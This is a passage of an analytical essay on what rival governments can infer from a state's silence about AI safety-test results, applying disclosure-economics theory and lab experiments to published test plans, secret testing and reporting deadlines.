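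California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes some of this testing more predictable. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets or national security, but as far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. A rival can learn much more from a labelled redaction than from silence, because it knows that the removed material exists. Developers send assessments of the risks from their own internal use of their models to a state emergency office, where foreign readers cannot see them.

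Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to send the EU's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most advanced models. They agreed to publish only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. B could infer from the code that such a report probably exists, but a Chinese or American official could not read it.

Outside evaluators may add to the record of what has been tested. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) noted that the leading companies have committed to giving evaluators access to their operations. But the Associated Press pointed out that the companies can limit that access and skip the evaluations.

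### Which traces should move B's estimate most?

The table ranks these traces by how much each should change a careful reader's q, strongest first. The ranking is a judgement about how closely each trace is tied to a particular test, and nobody has measured the effects.

| Trace | Government civilian tests | Classified tests | Company tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published result on a named model | Settles that test, raises q for similar ones | No change | The same, if a company publishes it |
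| Notice that a named model will be tested | Large rise | No change | No change |
| A law requiring risk summaries at release | No change | No change | Large rise for released models |
| An order to set up secret cyber testing | No change | Large rise for cyber, none for biology | Small rise |
| A total with no list | Moderate rise | Small rise | No change |
| New test materials or shared guidance | Small rise | Small rise | Small rise |
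| A small budget and no permanent head | Small fall | No change | No change |
| A halt on publication | No change | No change | No change |

Very little in the table lowers q. Public documents can show that a test took place but can rarely show that one didn't, so a reader who keeps collecting them will tend to become more suspicious. This is a fault in the method if the reader doesn't consider what the documents would be expected to mention if a test had taken place. An analyst who was almost certain that A's institute would mention any biological testing in its annual review should lower q if the review mentions none. Few analysts record such expectations in advance, and without them every document seems to point toward testing.

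The three columns also affect B's interpretation of silence differently. A classified test stays secret whatever the result, so it adds nothing to the weight of silence, however sure B is that it took place. Suppose B thinks there is a 60% chance that a company in A ran the biological test and a 90% chance that it would publish a pass. B puts these chances at 50% and 20% for A's civilian institute, and at 30% and zero for a classified programme. If the three decide independently, hide every failure and share their findings with A's government, the weight of silence is about 2.4, and B's estimate of the chance of failure rises from 20% to 38%.

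If B's spies then confirmed the classified test, B's estimate of the danger would stay at 38%. The chance that A's officials know of a failure would rise from 32% to 38%, which might matter to B's diplomats. If B learned instead that the company had run its test, its estimate of the danger would rise to 74%. B could therefore learn more about the model from a company's job advertisement for biosecurity testers than from a secret report on a military laboratory.

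## Do real readers draw the inference from silence?

Even with a good estimate of q, B has to draw the right conclusion from A's silence. Economists have tested whether people can do this in experiments where volunteers play the sender and the reader for money.

### Sellers who may have nothing to report

King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, studied the laboratory setting closest to one where rivals do not know what a state has tested. In their asset market, the seller may or may not know the asset's quality. A seller who knows it can disclose it or stay silent. Buyers then bid against each other, and if the seller is silent, they do not know whether the seller is uninformed or withholding information.

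Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) summarise the result in *Motivated Skepticism*, writing that unraveling fails more when the seller is less likely to be informed. They report the same finding from a 2003 experiment by Dickhaut and colleagues. Both results fit Dye's model, in which a tested state hides less as q rises.

### The five grades in a laboratory

Bidders in an auction can make mistakes that have nothing to do with silence, and these may affect what sellers disclose. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, therefore ran a simpler test with 324 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5 and showed it to a sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The reader then guessed the number. Readers earned more for a closer guess, and senders earned more for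 a higher guess.

These are the same rules as in the example with five safety grades. The reader knew that the sender had a number and should have taken silence to mean a 1.

Senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11% of the 1s. Among volunteers who kept one role throughout and never learned the true number, readers who saw no report guessed 2.24 on average, while the unreported numbers averaged 1.73. A reader who drew no inference from silence would have guessed 3, so these readers made about 60% of the full correction from 3 to 1.73.

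In this laboratory experiment, silence did not prove that the number was a 1, even to a perfect reader. In the same group, silence was about four times as likely after a 1 as after a higher number, which should have raised the reader's estimate of the chance of a 1 from 20% to 51%. In the pass/fail model, silence is equally strong evidence of a failure when A hides every failure and q is 0.75.

When asked afterwards what readers had guessed on seeing no report, senders said 2.27 on average, which was almost exactly right. Because readers guessed above 2, hiding a 2 was profitable. Readers were less accurate about senders. They thought senders had reported about 27% of the 2s, when the true figure was 42%, so they overestimated how often silence hid a middling number. When Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each reader was, most were close to one extreme or the other. An average of 60%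 can therefore combine people who read silence correctly with people who hardly react to it.

If B's analysts also made only 60% of the correction, and A knew this, A would have a reason to hide more. For the test with results spread evenly from 0 to 1, at q = 0.75, A's disclosure threshold would rise from 0.33 to 0.40. B would rate the models A stayed silent about at 0.40, when they were worth only 0.34 on average.

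### What feedback changes

One group of 90 volunteers learned the secret number after every round. Over the last 15 rounds, their average guess after silence was 1.50 and the true average was 1.46, so the error had almost disappeared. Volunteers who kept one role and got no feedback still guessed 2.18 on average in those rounds, when the true average was 1.59.

Jin and colleagues tried other remedies, with little success. Some volunteers switched between sending and reading, but without feedback they overestimated hidden numbers by about as much as volunteers who only read. Paying readers ten times as much for one more guess did not significantly reduce their losses. Nor did showing them how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number.

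Governments seldom get the kind of feedback that worked with volunteers. If A hides a failed test, B may not find out for decades, if ever. B's analysts might know from experience how their own government withholds results, but the volunteers who switched roles had comparable experience and still misread other people's silence. A general record of what A publishes and withholds may not be enough either, since the volunteers had a more complete one than B could ever compile.

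### Choosing three results out of fifty

In those experiments the sender had at most one thing to report. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studied how readers cope with selective reporting, using 414 students at Columbia and New York University.

In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each ball carried a letter from A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were As and 10% were Ds, and in the yellow urn these proportions were reversed. The sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show the reader up to K of them. The reader then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Readers earned the most for accurate answers, while senders earned more when the reader's answer was higher. In the AI setting, a red urn would be a safe model, and each ball would be one run of a test.

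K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50. Each student played 30 rounds with one combination. The theory predicts that senders will show their K best balls, so readers should discount the same balls more heavily as N rises. If the sender drew three balls and all are As, the urn is 99% likely to be red. The probability falls to 93% if they are the best three of ten, and to 53% if they are the best three of fifty, because a yellow urn would also produce at least three As in fifty draws 89% of the time.

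Readers should also become more sceptical as K falls. One A chosen from ten balls makes a red urn 61% likely, compared with 93% for three As chosen from ten.

The senders mostly behaved as predicted. When they could show every ball, they left out about a third, somewhat more than the theory allows. When they had 10 or 50 balls, they almost always showed as many as they could and picked good ones. In the last 15 rounds, which Farina and colleagues analysed, 56% of senders followed the predicted strategy at least 80% of the time.

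Readers were more sceptical when the sender had drawn more balls, as Rappoport's theorem implies for readers who expect more evidence, but they weren't sceptical enough. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% when the sender had drawn one ball, which was exactly right, and at 64% when the sender had drawn fifty, where the theoretical answer is 50%. When they compared sets of balls of the same average quality, they lowered their answers by 64% to 80% of the amount the senders' actual behaviour justified. The Harvard volunteers made a similar share of the correction for silence.

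The table shows how closely the reader's answer tracked the urn's colour, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The middle column gives the figure for an ideal reader who knew how these senders behaved.

| Balls the sender could show (K) | Balls the sender had (N) | Theory | Ideal reader of these senders | Actual readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
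| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Most of the loss came from senders selecting which balls to show. When senders could show three balls, the figure for actual readers fell from 0.59 to 0.15 as the number of balls to choose from rose from three to fifty. To measure the effect of concealment, Farina and colleagues simulated a rule that required senders with a single ball to show it. The figure stayed at 0.32, or rose to 0.34 if readers also interpreted the ball correctly on average.

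Readers overestimated the chance of a red urn by 10 to 15 percentage points when the sender showed nothing, and by a similar 5 to 12 points when the sender had picked the balls from a larger set. But senders with 10 or 50 balls nearly always showed some, so their readers saw selected evidence in almost every round.

A reader sometimes does better when the sender has more evidence to choose from. When the sender could show three balls, the ideal reader did better if the sender had ten balls than if the sender had only three. A yellow urn seldom gives three A balls in ten draws, so the sender usually has to show something worse. A moderately large set of results therefore need not make A's reports less useful, as long as B knows roughly how large the set is and A publishes a fair number of the results.

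Some senders also refused to mislead. In the rounds with three balls to show, 9% of senders with ten balls and 17% of those with fifty showed their best balls when the urn was red but often their worst when it was yellow. With ten balls, this cost them nearly half their earnings. Their behavior explains much of why an ideal reader could learn more than the theory predicted, especially with fifty balls. A testing office may employ a few such people, but they would need authority over what it publishes.

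The main difference from B's position is that these students knew N, the number of results the sender had. Farina and colleagues told them N so that wrong guesses about it could not explain their mistakes, and the students were still too trusting. B also has to estimate N, and the experiment does not show how well people do that. Farina and colleagues did extend the theory to an N that only the sender knows. In the simplest case, with one ball to show and two kinds of ball, their main predictions still held.

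Another experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, examined how a report on one subject affects what readers infer from silence on another. When senders could disclose two attributes instead of one, they disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected readers to grow suspicious of whatever they left out. Readers did not become more suspicious. If B's analysts respond the same way, A could publish a reassuring result on hacking without drawing as much attention to its silence on biology as the theory predicts.

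### Readers who want a particular answer

Officials in B may also hope for a particular conclusion. Hagenbach and Saucet tested how such hopes affect scepticism in an online experiment with 2,000 games. Readers first took an IQ test. In some games, the sender then sent a truthful but possibly vague message about the reader's rank on the test, such as a range of places. In others, the message was about a meaningless rank. Readers earned more for guessing the rank accurately, and they did not find out afterwards whether they were right.

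The researchers also varied what the sender wanted. Some senders earned more if the reader guessed a good rank. A sceptical reader would assume the worst rank in the range, since a sender with better news would have been more precise. Other senders earned more if the reader guessed a bad rank, so a sceptical reader would assume the best rank in the range.

Readers were significantly less sceptical than readers of meaningless ranks when scepticism meant believing that they had done badly on the IQ test, but no more sceptical when it meant believing that they had done well. Within the IQ games, they also drew the sceptical conclusion less often when it was very unwelcome than when it was mildly unwelcome. In a later version of the paper, from 2024, Hagenbach and Saucet offer two explanations. Readers may work out the sceptical answer and then talk themselves out of it, or they may reason step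 by step and stop early if they dislike where the steps are leading.

For governments, the experiment applies most clearly to officials who want A's model to be safe, perhaps because they are about to sign an agreement with A or do not want to pay for vaccines. It suggests that such officials would infer too little from A's silence.

The experiment gives much less support to the fear that hawks in B will read too much into A's silence. An official who wants to think the worst of A resembles the readers for whom scepticism was flattering, and they were no more sceptical than neutral readers. But complete scepticism was the theoretically correct response in this experiment, and readers who had already reached the end of the range that was worst for the sender could not go further. Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that neutral readers may already have been near their limit.

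A may never have run the test, so B can read too much into A's silence. An experiment on hawkish readers would need senders who sometimes have no information, so that readers could err by being too suspicious as well as too trusting.

Pride in one's own intelligence is also a different motive from hostility to a rival. A hostile official may enjoy believing that A is hiding something without wanting A's model to be dangerous. The experiment can't separate these two wishes, because its senders always had a rank to report.

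### What can company records add?

Outside the laboratory, readers also seem to infer too little from silence. Jin and colleagues cite work by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo on film studios that don't show a film to critics before its release. These films tend to be worse, and the data suggest audiences don't fully realise this. Audiences are in a better position than B, since they know the film exists and the studio could have shown it to critics.

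Accounting researchers have studied the same problem from the sender's side. Farina and colleagues cite Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic's *How Often Do Managers Withhold Information?* (2020), among other studies, as evidence of excessive concealment outside and inside the laboratory.

Researchers can't see which silent managers are hiding a forecast, but they can choose a model of disclosure and find the value of q that would produce the pattern they observe. In Dye's model with equally likely results, a sender who has a result with probability q is silent with probability √(1 − q). If firms are silent 60% of the time, q must be 1 − 0.6², or 64%. Firms then hide results below 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. They hide a result in 24% of all cases and have nothing to report in 36%, so two in five silent firms are hiding something.

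The results that firms publish can be used to test the model. If many of them fall below 0.375, the model is missing something, such as a cost that varies from case to case, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu found for American earnings forecasts. Companies also have to publish their actual earnings later, so researchers can see roughly what news a silent manager might have had and whether silence tended to come before bad results.

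Nobody can do the same for states and AI tests, because there are too few reports. If A could have reported on ten combinations of model and danger and was silent on six, the observed rate of silence would again be 60%. But with ten cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which puts q between 23% and 93%. With as many observations as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu had, more than 19,000, the same calculation would estimate q to within about one percentage point.

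CAISI's four reports on named models were all about Chinese models, so they give little evidence of how often it withholds results on American ones. Its silences before and after the June halt on publishing also don't belong in the same sample. A company eventually has to publish its earnings, but a state doesn't have to publish its test results, so even with many more reports, researchers would have no later figure to compare the silences with.

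### Can students stand in for intelligence analysts?

None of these experiments used professional analysts, and there are reasons to expect analysts to do better. They work in teams for weeks, and they can consider silence alongside intercepted messages or budget documents. Hagenbach and Saucet found that readers with higher IQ scores were more sceptical, so an intelligence service that recruits people who reason well should have more sceptical readers. Analysts also follow the same state for years, whereas each student in the experiments kept getting a new, anonymous partner.

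Analysts' experience may not help much with this inference, though. The Harvard volunteers were corrected by finding out quickly and repeatedly that they had been wrong, but an analyst can spend a career on A without ever learning what a silence concealed. Higher stakes did not correct the volunteers, so the seriousness of the subject is unlikely to correct analysts by itself.

The analysts could also err in the other direction. In the laboratory, guesses that were too high or too low carried similar penalties. An intelligence service suffers more from missing a biological danger than from raising a false alarm, so its analysts may lean towards the alarming reading. They must also consider that A may never have run the test, a possibility that makes complete scepticism an error. Among the experiments described here, only the asset markets included it. The students' excessive trust is therefore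 reasonable evidence about readers who know that a finding exists, but weak evidence about whether analysts who are unsure of that would trust too much or too little.

Investors are closer to analysts in some respects, since many are professionals with money at risk. But they see thousands of forecasts followed by actual earnings, feedback that governments lack, and they can assume that most managers want a higher share price. Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, modelled a relationship more like the one between A and B. Two competing firms may each fail to learn about demand, and they disclose selectively to influence each other's behaviour. Each firm therefore has to work out what the other wants it to do before it can interpret a silence.

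An intelligence service could create some of the missing feedback by recording its estimates of other states' testing and checking them against later disclosures. In 2026, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute referred to internal tests it had run the year before, so a foreign analyst who had written down in 2025 how likely those tests were could have checked the estimate. Disclosed tests would not be typical, since a state is probably more willing to reveal old tests that went well, but they would at least show analysts whether they had been assuming too much testing or too little.

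## Would published test plans make silence telling again?

An analyst in B who has to infer q from budgets and job advertisements would be better off if A announced its tests beforehand. A test plan lists the tests a state will run and when it will report the results, and is published before those results are known. Britain's AI Security Institute came close to publishing one when it said it would test Kimi K3 once the model's weights were out, but it gave no date for reporting. The economic theory of such plans deals with researchers and drug companies, so the calculations below again apply it to A and B by analogy.

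Suppose A publishes a plan to run a biological-weapons test on a named model and report by 1 June, but no report has appeared by 2 June. B knows that A planned the test and is unsure only whether A carried it out in time. The completion rate, c, is the probability that a test listed in a plan has been carried out by its reporting date. It replaces q, so the weight of silence becomes 1/(1 − c). At c = 0.95 the weight is 20, and B's estimate of the chance of failure rises from 20% to 83%.

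Of 100 models with such a plan, A would publish 76 passes and hide 19 failures. It would be silent about 24 models, and 20 of those would fail, so B would estimate an 83% chance of failure when A is silent. With no plan and q = 0.75, B's estimate was 50%.

The calculation assumes that A publishes all its passes, though A may hide every failure. If A classified one pass in ten, the weight would fall from 20 to about 7 and B's estimate to 63%. When results fall on a continuous scale, the plan also leads A to disclose more of them. With results spread evenly from 0 to 1, A's disclosure threshold falls from 0.33 at q = 0.75 to 0.18 at c = 0.95.

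B still has to estimate c, and counting missed deadlines isn't enough. If A reported on 76 of 100 listed tests, it might have finished 95 and hidden 19 failures, or finished 76 and published everything. B can tell these apart by counting the failures A reported, since an A that publishes everything would have about 15 among its 76 reports. This takes a long record, because even an A that published everything would have a 19% chance of reporting no failures in its first ten plans.

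B could be certain that a missing report hides a failure, as in the unraveling argument, only if c were 1. The plan would also need a fixed reporting date, a fixed format for results and a list that covers the dangers B cares about.

### Tests that A doesn't finish

No state can promise to finish every test, since a laboratory may lose its funding or the developer may withdraw the model halfway through. Even a few genuine cancellations matter, because a small doubt about c weakens B's inference as much as the same doubt about q did.

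A might also stop a test when the early results look bad and then truthfully say that it has no finding. This doesn't improve B's opinion of the model, just as avoiding the test wouldn't. If A finished 95% of the tests on models that would pass but only half of those on models that would fail, B would still respond to silence by estimating an 83% chance that the model would fail. But A would be hiding a finished result in only 10 of the 24 silences instead of 19.

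A can make a cancellation more believable by announcing it early. If A cancels a trial with novices before the first volunteer arrives, A can't have learned anything from it, and B has little reason to revise its estimate unless A has tested the model in some other way. A plan should therefore give a starting date as well as a reporting date, and B should treat any cancellation after the start as silence.

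### What a reporting date adds

If A says that a test has begun but not when results are due, silence becomes more telling only gradually. Suppose the test certainly began, takes three months on average, and has the same chance of finishing each week, however long it has already run. Suppose also that A publishes a clean result at once. The chance that the test is still running after t months is then e^(−t/3), so the weight of silence is e^(t/3), which is 2.7 after three months and 7.4 after six.

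If B thinks the test began with probability s, the weight is 1/(1 − s + s·e^(−t/3)), which never exceeds 1/(1 − s) however long B waits. The table shows both cases, with s = 0.75 in the second and a starting estimate of 20% as before.

| Months of silence | Weight if the test certainly began | B's estimate of failure | Weight if it began with probability 0.75 | B's estimate of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
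| 3 | 2.7 | 40% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 6 | 7.4 | 65% | 2.8 | 42% |
| 9 | 20 | 83% | 3.5 | 47% |
| 12 | 55 | 93% | 3.8 | 49% |

Patience can't replace knowing that the test began. In the second case B's estimate would stay below 50% even after ten years.

The first case also shows that c depends on the promised date. For this test, the completion rate is 95% if A promises to report within nine months and 63% if it promises to report within three. Silence after a short deadline is therefore only weak evidence, while a long deadline makes B wait. If A always holds its reports until the promised day, silence before that day has a weight of 1, and B's estimate changes only when the day passes.

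A must not be able to move the date. Companies and universities running drug trials declare their own completion dates, and TranspariMED's *Investigation* describes a reporter's finding that these often didn't fit when recruitment had ended. If A postpones its report, B can keep counting from the original date.

Fixed dates also stop A from gaining by choosing when to disclose. In *Not Only What But also When*, investors respond better to a later disclosure, and they never see when the manager learned the facts. An earlier draft of the paper also shows that an early disclosure loses value as time passes without another one.

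Suppose there are two tests with unrelated results, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and A has an even chance of learning each result in each period. If A publishes one good result in the first period and nothing later, B rates the missing result at 0.33. Now suppose A instead learns and publishes the same result in the second period, and would have published any result above 0.2 in the first. Then A can't have been holding a missing result between 0.2 and 0.33 since the first period. Those results are worse than B's average for the missing one, so ruling them out raises B's rating to 0.34. A therefore gains slightly just by publishing later.

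The same model predicts that managers who care more about the current share price disclose earlier. A government that wants to look responsible at next month's summit would likewise publish results it might otherwise have held back. If each test has a reporting date, events on A's calendar matter less, because B can see which reports are late.

### Fixing what will count as the result

If the plan commits A only to a test of "biological risk", A can choose afterwards what to report. The plan needs to specify the model version, whether the safeguards will be off, the number of runs and how they will be scored. A should also have to publish the score, since a statement that the model passed doesn't show how narrowly it passed.

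Economists who run experiments sometimes depart from their published plans. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, treat any such departure as selective reporting, even by an honest researcher, because the researcher reports the extra result only if the data come out in a certain way. In one of their examples, a study of sleep among poor city-dwellers, the plan named daily net savings as the main measure of saving. The researchers sensibly came to prefer deposits, but only after seeing in the data that participants had withdrawn large sums just before the study ended.

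Sarfati and Vilfort propose that researchers who depart from their plan state which results would have led them to do so, and then correct their estimates accordingly. The correction is small if the data lie well inside the range of those results and can be large if they lie near its edge. No correction is needed if the researchers departed from the plan for a reason unrelated to the data, such as the arrival of a better method.

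The difference could matter a great deal to B. Suppose, as before, that a dangerous model passes a test by luck 30% of the time and a safe model passes 90% of the time. The plan names one way of measuring the danger, but A publishes a pass on a second, equally reliable measure. If A switched for an unrelated reason, the pass lowers B's estimate of the danger from 20% to 8%. If A switches only when the model fails the first measure, the same pass raises B's estimate to 37%, since a dangerous model is much more likely than a safe one to have failed that measure. Without the plan, B wouldn't know about the first measure.

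Very strict plans have a drawback, because testers can't always choose the right method in advance. The sleep study's 31-page plan still left one analysis open because the right method depended on the result of an earlier step. AI testers have the same problem when a model does something nobody expected. Sarfati and Vilfort cite a 2023 survey in which 83% of experimental economists accepted departures from a plan as long as researchers disclosed them. A could follow the same rule by publishing the planned result first and any extra ones beside it.

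### Tests that the plan leaves out

Publishing a plan changes how B interprets silence only for the tests A has listed. In the example with six possible tests, suppose A lists three and reports three passes on time. If q is still 0.75 for the other three, B expects 1.5 failures among them, as it did when A published three passes with no plan. A could list only hacking tests and meet every deadline, and B would still know no more about biological weapons.

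The list also has to cover the right models. A plan to test each model before its public release would leave out a version that A's military uses and never releases. B would learn most from a list that A didn't write alone. If the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected led Washington and Beijing to agree on a common list of dangers, a missing entry would at least be easy to spot.

### Could A run the tests secretly first?

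The main objection to test plans is that A may already know the results. A could run every test in secret, list only the ones its model passed in its plan, repeat them in public and report clean results by every deadline. Sarfati and Vilfort mention the same problem for economists who work with existing data, since it is hard to verify that they wrote the plan before looking at the data. A trained model raises the same problem because A can test it at any time.

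Suppose there is a 50% chance that A has secretly run a given test before publishing its plan. If the model failed, A leaves the test out. In every other case, A lists the test 80% of the time and otherwise omits it for an innocent reason, such as lack of staff. If the model would fail, the chance that A omits the test is 50% plus 20% of the remaining 50%, or 60%. If the model would pass, it is 20%. Omission is three times as likely if the model would fail, so seeing it raises B's estimate of the chance of failure from 20% to 43%.

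Once A publishes its test plans, B asks why a test is missing from them rather than why there is no report. The weight of an omission depends on how routinely A lists tests it has no reason to avoid. If A lists only half of them, the weight is 1.5 and B's estimate rises to 27%. If A lists 95% of them, the weight is 10.5 and the estimate rises to 72%.

Of the 100 models, A omits the test for 28, of which 12 would fail, and lists it for the other 72, of which 8 would fail. With c = 0.95, A publishes about 61 passes, compared with 60 when there was no plan and q = 0.75. The plan hardly changes the number of models that B can regard as safe, because a safe model gets a published pass only if A both lists the test and finishes it, which happens 76% of the time. A also misses about 11 deadlines, and B should put the chance of failure after a missed deadline at 71%. B can now divide the unreported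 models into a group with a 43% chance of failure and a smaller one with a 71% chance, where before it had to put all of them at 50%.

To gain more than that, B needs A to list the test before A can know the answer. A could do this by publishing its plan before the model finishes training. A could still test an early version, but if that test predicted the final result correctly three times in four, and everything else stayed the same, the weight of an omission would fall from 3 to 1.7, because A would mistakenly leave out tests of some safe models and list tests of some dangerous ones.

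Another way is for a third party to control access to the test. Sarfati and Vilfort point out that the US Census Bureau often requires researchers to get a detailed proposal approved before it releases restricted data. A body that both states trusted could withhold the test questions until A published its plan. A could still test the model on similar questions of its own, but it would be less sure how the model would do on the real ones.

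### Is it suspicious to publish no plan at all?

State A might refuse to publish any test plan. How much B should infer from the refusal depends on what A already knows about its model. If A knows nothing about how the model would do on the tests, its decision can't depend on the result, so the refusal has a weight of 1 and B's estimate stays at 20%.

Suppose instead that A has a hint that is right three times in four, such as an informal trial by its engineers, and that it refuses if the hint is bad. A may also refuse for unrelated reasons, such as a general rule of military secrecy. The table gives B's estimate of the chance of failure after a refusal, for a state that often has such reasons and for one that rarely does.

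| What A knows about the model | A refuses half the time anyway | A refuses one time in ten anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| A hint that is right three times in four | 26% | 37% |
| The result | 33% | 71% |

A government that classifies everything would refuse to disclose any result, so its refusal is weak evidence even if it knows the result. B should be more alarmed when a state that has published test plans for its last ten models publishes none for the eleventh.

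States that don't know how their models will do also have a reason to publish plans. Suppose B puts the chance of failure at 33% for a state that refuses. If a state that doesn't know publishes a plan, it can expect B's estimate to average no more than 20%, because it will probably pass and can then report the result. A state that already knows its model passes can expect an average of at most 4%, allowing for a 5% chance that it misses its deadline. Unless a state has other reasons for secrecy, it does better by refusing only if it knows or strongly suspects that its model fails. As more of the other states publish plans, refusing looks worse, much as silence did in the example with five grades.

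### What a reader can enforce

Kasy and Spiess (2022) make the strongest theoretical case for plans in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*. They model an analyst who reports to a decision-maker, such as a drug company reporting to a regulator. The analyst can leave results out but can't falsify them, and wants the same decision, such as approval, whatever the results. The decision-maker doesn't know which results the analyst has, so the analyst has what Kasy and Spiess call "plausible deniability".

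They first work out which decision rules a regulator can use without being outmanoeuvred. Under any such rule, reporting more must never hurt the analyst, or the analyst would report less. They then show that the regulator can use more rules if the analyst can send a message before seeing the data. At that point the analyst has reason to share expertise honestly, such as which experiments are likely to succeed, whereas after seeing the data the analyst would tailor the message to the results.

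In one example, an experiment has two sites, and the first produces data 90% of the time and the second 50%. If the regulator requires data from both, even an excellent drug can't win approval more than 45% of the time. If the regulator looks only at the first site, the limit is 90%, but anything the second site finds is ignored. An analyst who knows which sites will produce data could name them in advance, and the regulator could then hold the analyst to those. There is a 95% chance that at least one site produces data, so the limit would rise to 95%.

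The best rule for statistical tests lets the analyst choose a valid test in advance but requires assuming the worst about any missing result. For B, this means treating every missing report on a listed test as a failure, as if c were 1. This would penalize a state whose laboratory burned down, but it is less unfair because A chose the list knowing which tests it could finish. The rule would also encourage A to list only short and easy tests, making it harder to get a list that covers what matters.

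Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for rival states. It assumes that the analyst writes the plan before seeing any data, which rules out the secret tests described above. It also assumes that the decision-maker sets the rules, as a regulator or a journal editor can. Unlike a drug regulator, B has no approval to withhold. It also can't credibly promise to reward a full report, since A knows that B may use a frank result to demand stricter limits.

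### Models in which silence confesses without a plan

Other economic research finds that a reader may not need to see the testing at all. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2023), the sender starts out knowing no more than the reader, then secretly chooses what to find out, at no cost. Escudé shows that if the sender can prove at least some news that would leave it better off than the reader's starting opinion does, the reader learns everything the sender found out. This holds even though the sender can't prove how it investigated.

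In one of his examples, adapted to A and B, B starts by thinking there is a one in three chance that A's model is safe. A gains nothing if B's belief stays below 40%, 1 if it is between 40% and 80%, and 3 if it is above 80%. An auditor can certify only that the evidence makes the model at least 50% likely to be safe, and A can always say nothing.

A would like B to think that a certified model has an 80% chance of being safe. But if B thought so, A could use a more lenient test without B noticing and earn certificates more often. B therefore assumes that the chance is exactly 50%. A's best choice is a test that fails half of the unsafe models and passes everything else. Of 300 models, 100 are safe. A gets certificates for those and for 100 unsafe models, and says nothing about the other 100 unsafe models.

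Silence therefore fully reveals a bad finding, even though B has seen no plan or inventory. If B gave silent states any benefit of the doubt, A could choose a test that left only the worst models in the silent group, and B would be wrong to trust them. But knowing A's findings is of limited use to B, because A has chosen to find out very little, and half of the models with certificates are unsafe.

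In *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023), the sender can run one experiment after another. It can prove each outcome but can't prove that it ran no more experiments. To reveal a later outcome, it must also reveal all the earlier ones, but it can stop disclosing at any point in the sequence.

Lou's example is a professor who wants a pay rise from a dean. The dean thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. She will give a small rise if her estimate reaches 40% and a big one if it reaches 80%. If the dean could see every experiment, the professor would choose a lenient one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass would lift her estimate to exactly 40%.

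This stops working if the dean can't see the experiments. After a pass, the professor could secretly run a second, perfectly accurate experiment, reveal the result if the research turns out to be good and hide it otherwise. The dean would realise that a professor who shows only the first pass has probably failed the second experiment. The professor does better with a single strict experiment that bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass then raises the dean's belief to 80%, and the professor gains nothing from a second experiment. On these figures the professor gets the big rise a quarter of the time, although Lou's draft, marked preliminary, gives 40%.

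When B can't see what else A has run, A has a reason to prefer demanding tests, because B will suspect that a state with an easy pass has also tried something harder. Lou concludes that a sender who gathers evidence covertly discloses essentially all of it.

Both models leave out the problem Dye introduced. Their senders can always get evidence for free, so none is silent because it couldn't get any. Escudé notes that settings like Dye's don't fully unravel. His result would apply to A only if B were sure that A could have tested its model whenever it wanted.

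### Could openness discourage testing?

The strongest argument against published test plans is that they may make it easier for a state not to test. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) compare a sender who gathers evidence in secret with one whose reader can watch the gathering, when both gathering and certifying evidence are costly. They find that the reader never does better by watching, and often does worse.

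Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and B rates each model at its expected safety. Testing takes very little effort, and certifying a result is as bad for A as losing 0.1 of its rating. If B can see everything A does, A runs no tests, because B's rating will average 0.5 whatever A does, and testing and certifying can only leave A worse off. B sees that A hasn't tested, so it doesn't hold the silence against A and rates the model at 0.5.

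Staying ignorant is less attractive to A when B can't see what A tests. If B rated silence at 0.5, A could test in secret and publish any result above 0.6. B expects this and rates silence lower. In the resulting equilibrium, A finds out only whether the model is above or below 0.2. It publishes if the model is above, which earns a rating of 0.6, and stays silent otherwise, which earns 0.1. B learns something about the model, and A is worse off, averaging 0.42 after costs.

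By this argument, a published plan could harm B. A could publish a plan that lists no biological tests, let inspectors confirm that it runs none, and so avoid suspicion. This works only if B can verify that A does no testing outside the plan. Otherwise, B would go on suspecting secret tests. The danger is therefore greatest when somebody can certify a complete list of A's tests, which would otherwise be the best arrangement for B.

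The result also depends on A's motives. Whitmeyer and Zhang's sender wants a high rating on average and has no use of its own for the evidence. A government has to protect its own population from a pathogen, so it may want to test whatever B thinks. B's response may also not be proportional to A's rating. Suppose B starts with a 20% estimate of failure. If B imposes export controls only when its estimate reaches 30%, A avoids them by openly not testing. If B imposes them at 15%, A faces controls unless it tests, and an open test gives it an 80% chance of avoiding them.

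Whitmeyer and Zhang argue that their findings also hold in Dye's setting. But they allow that openness might be better for the reader when the sender can hide evidence, which B suspects A of doing.

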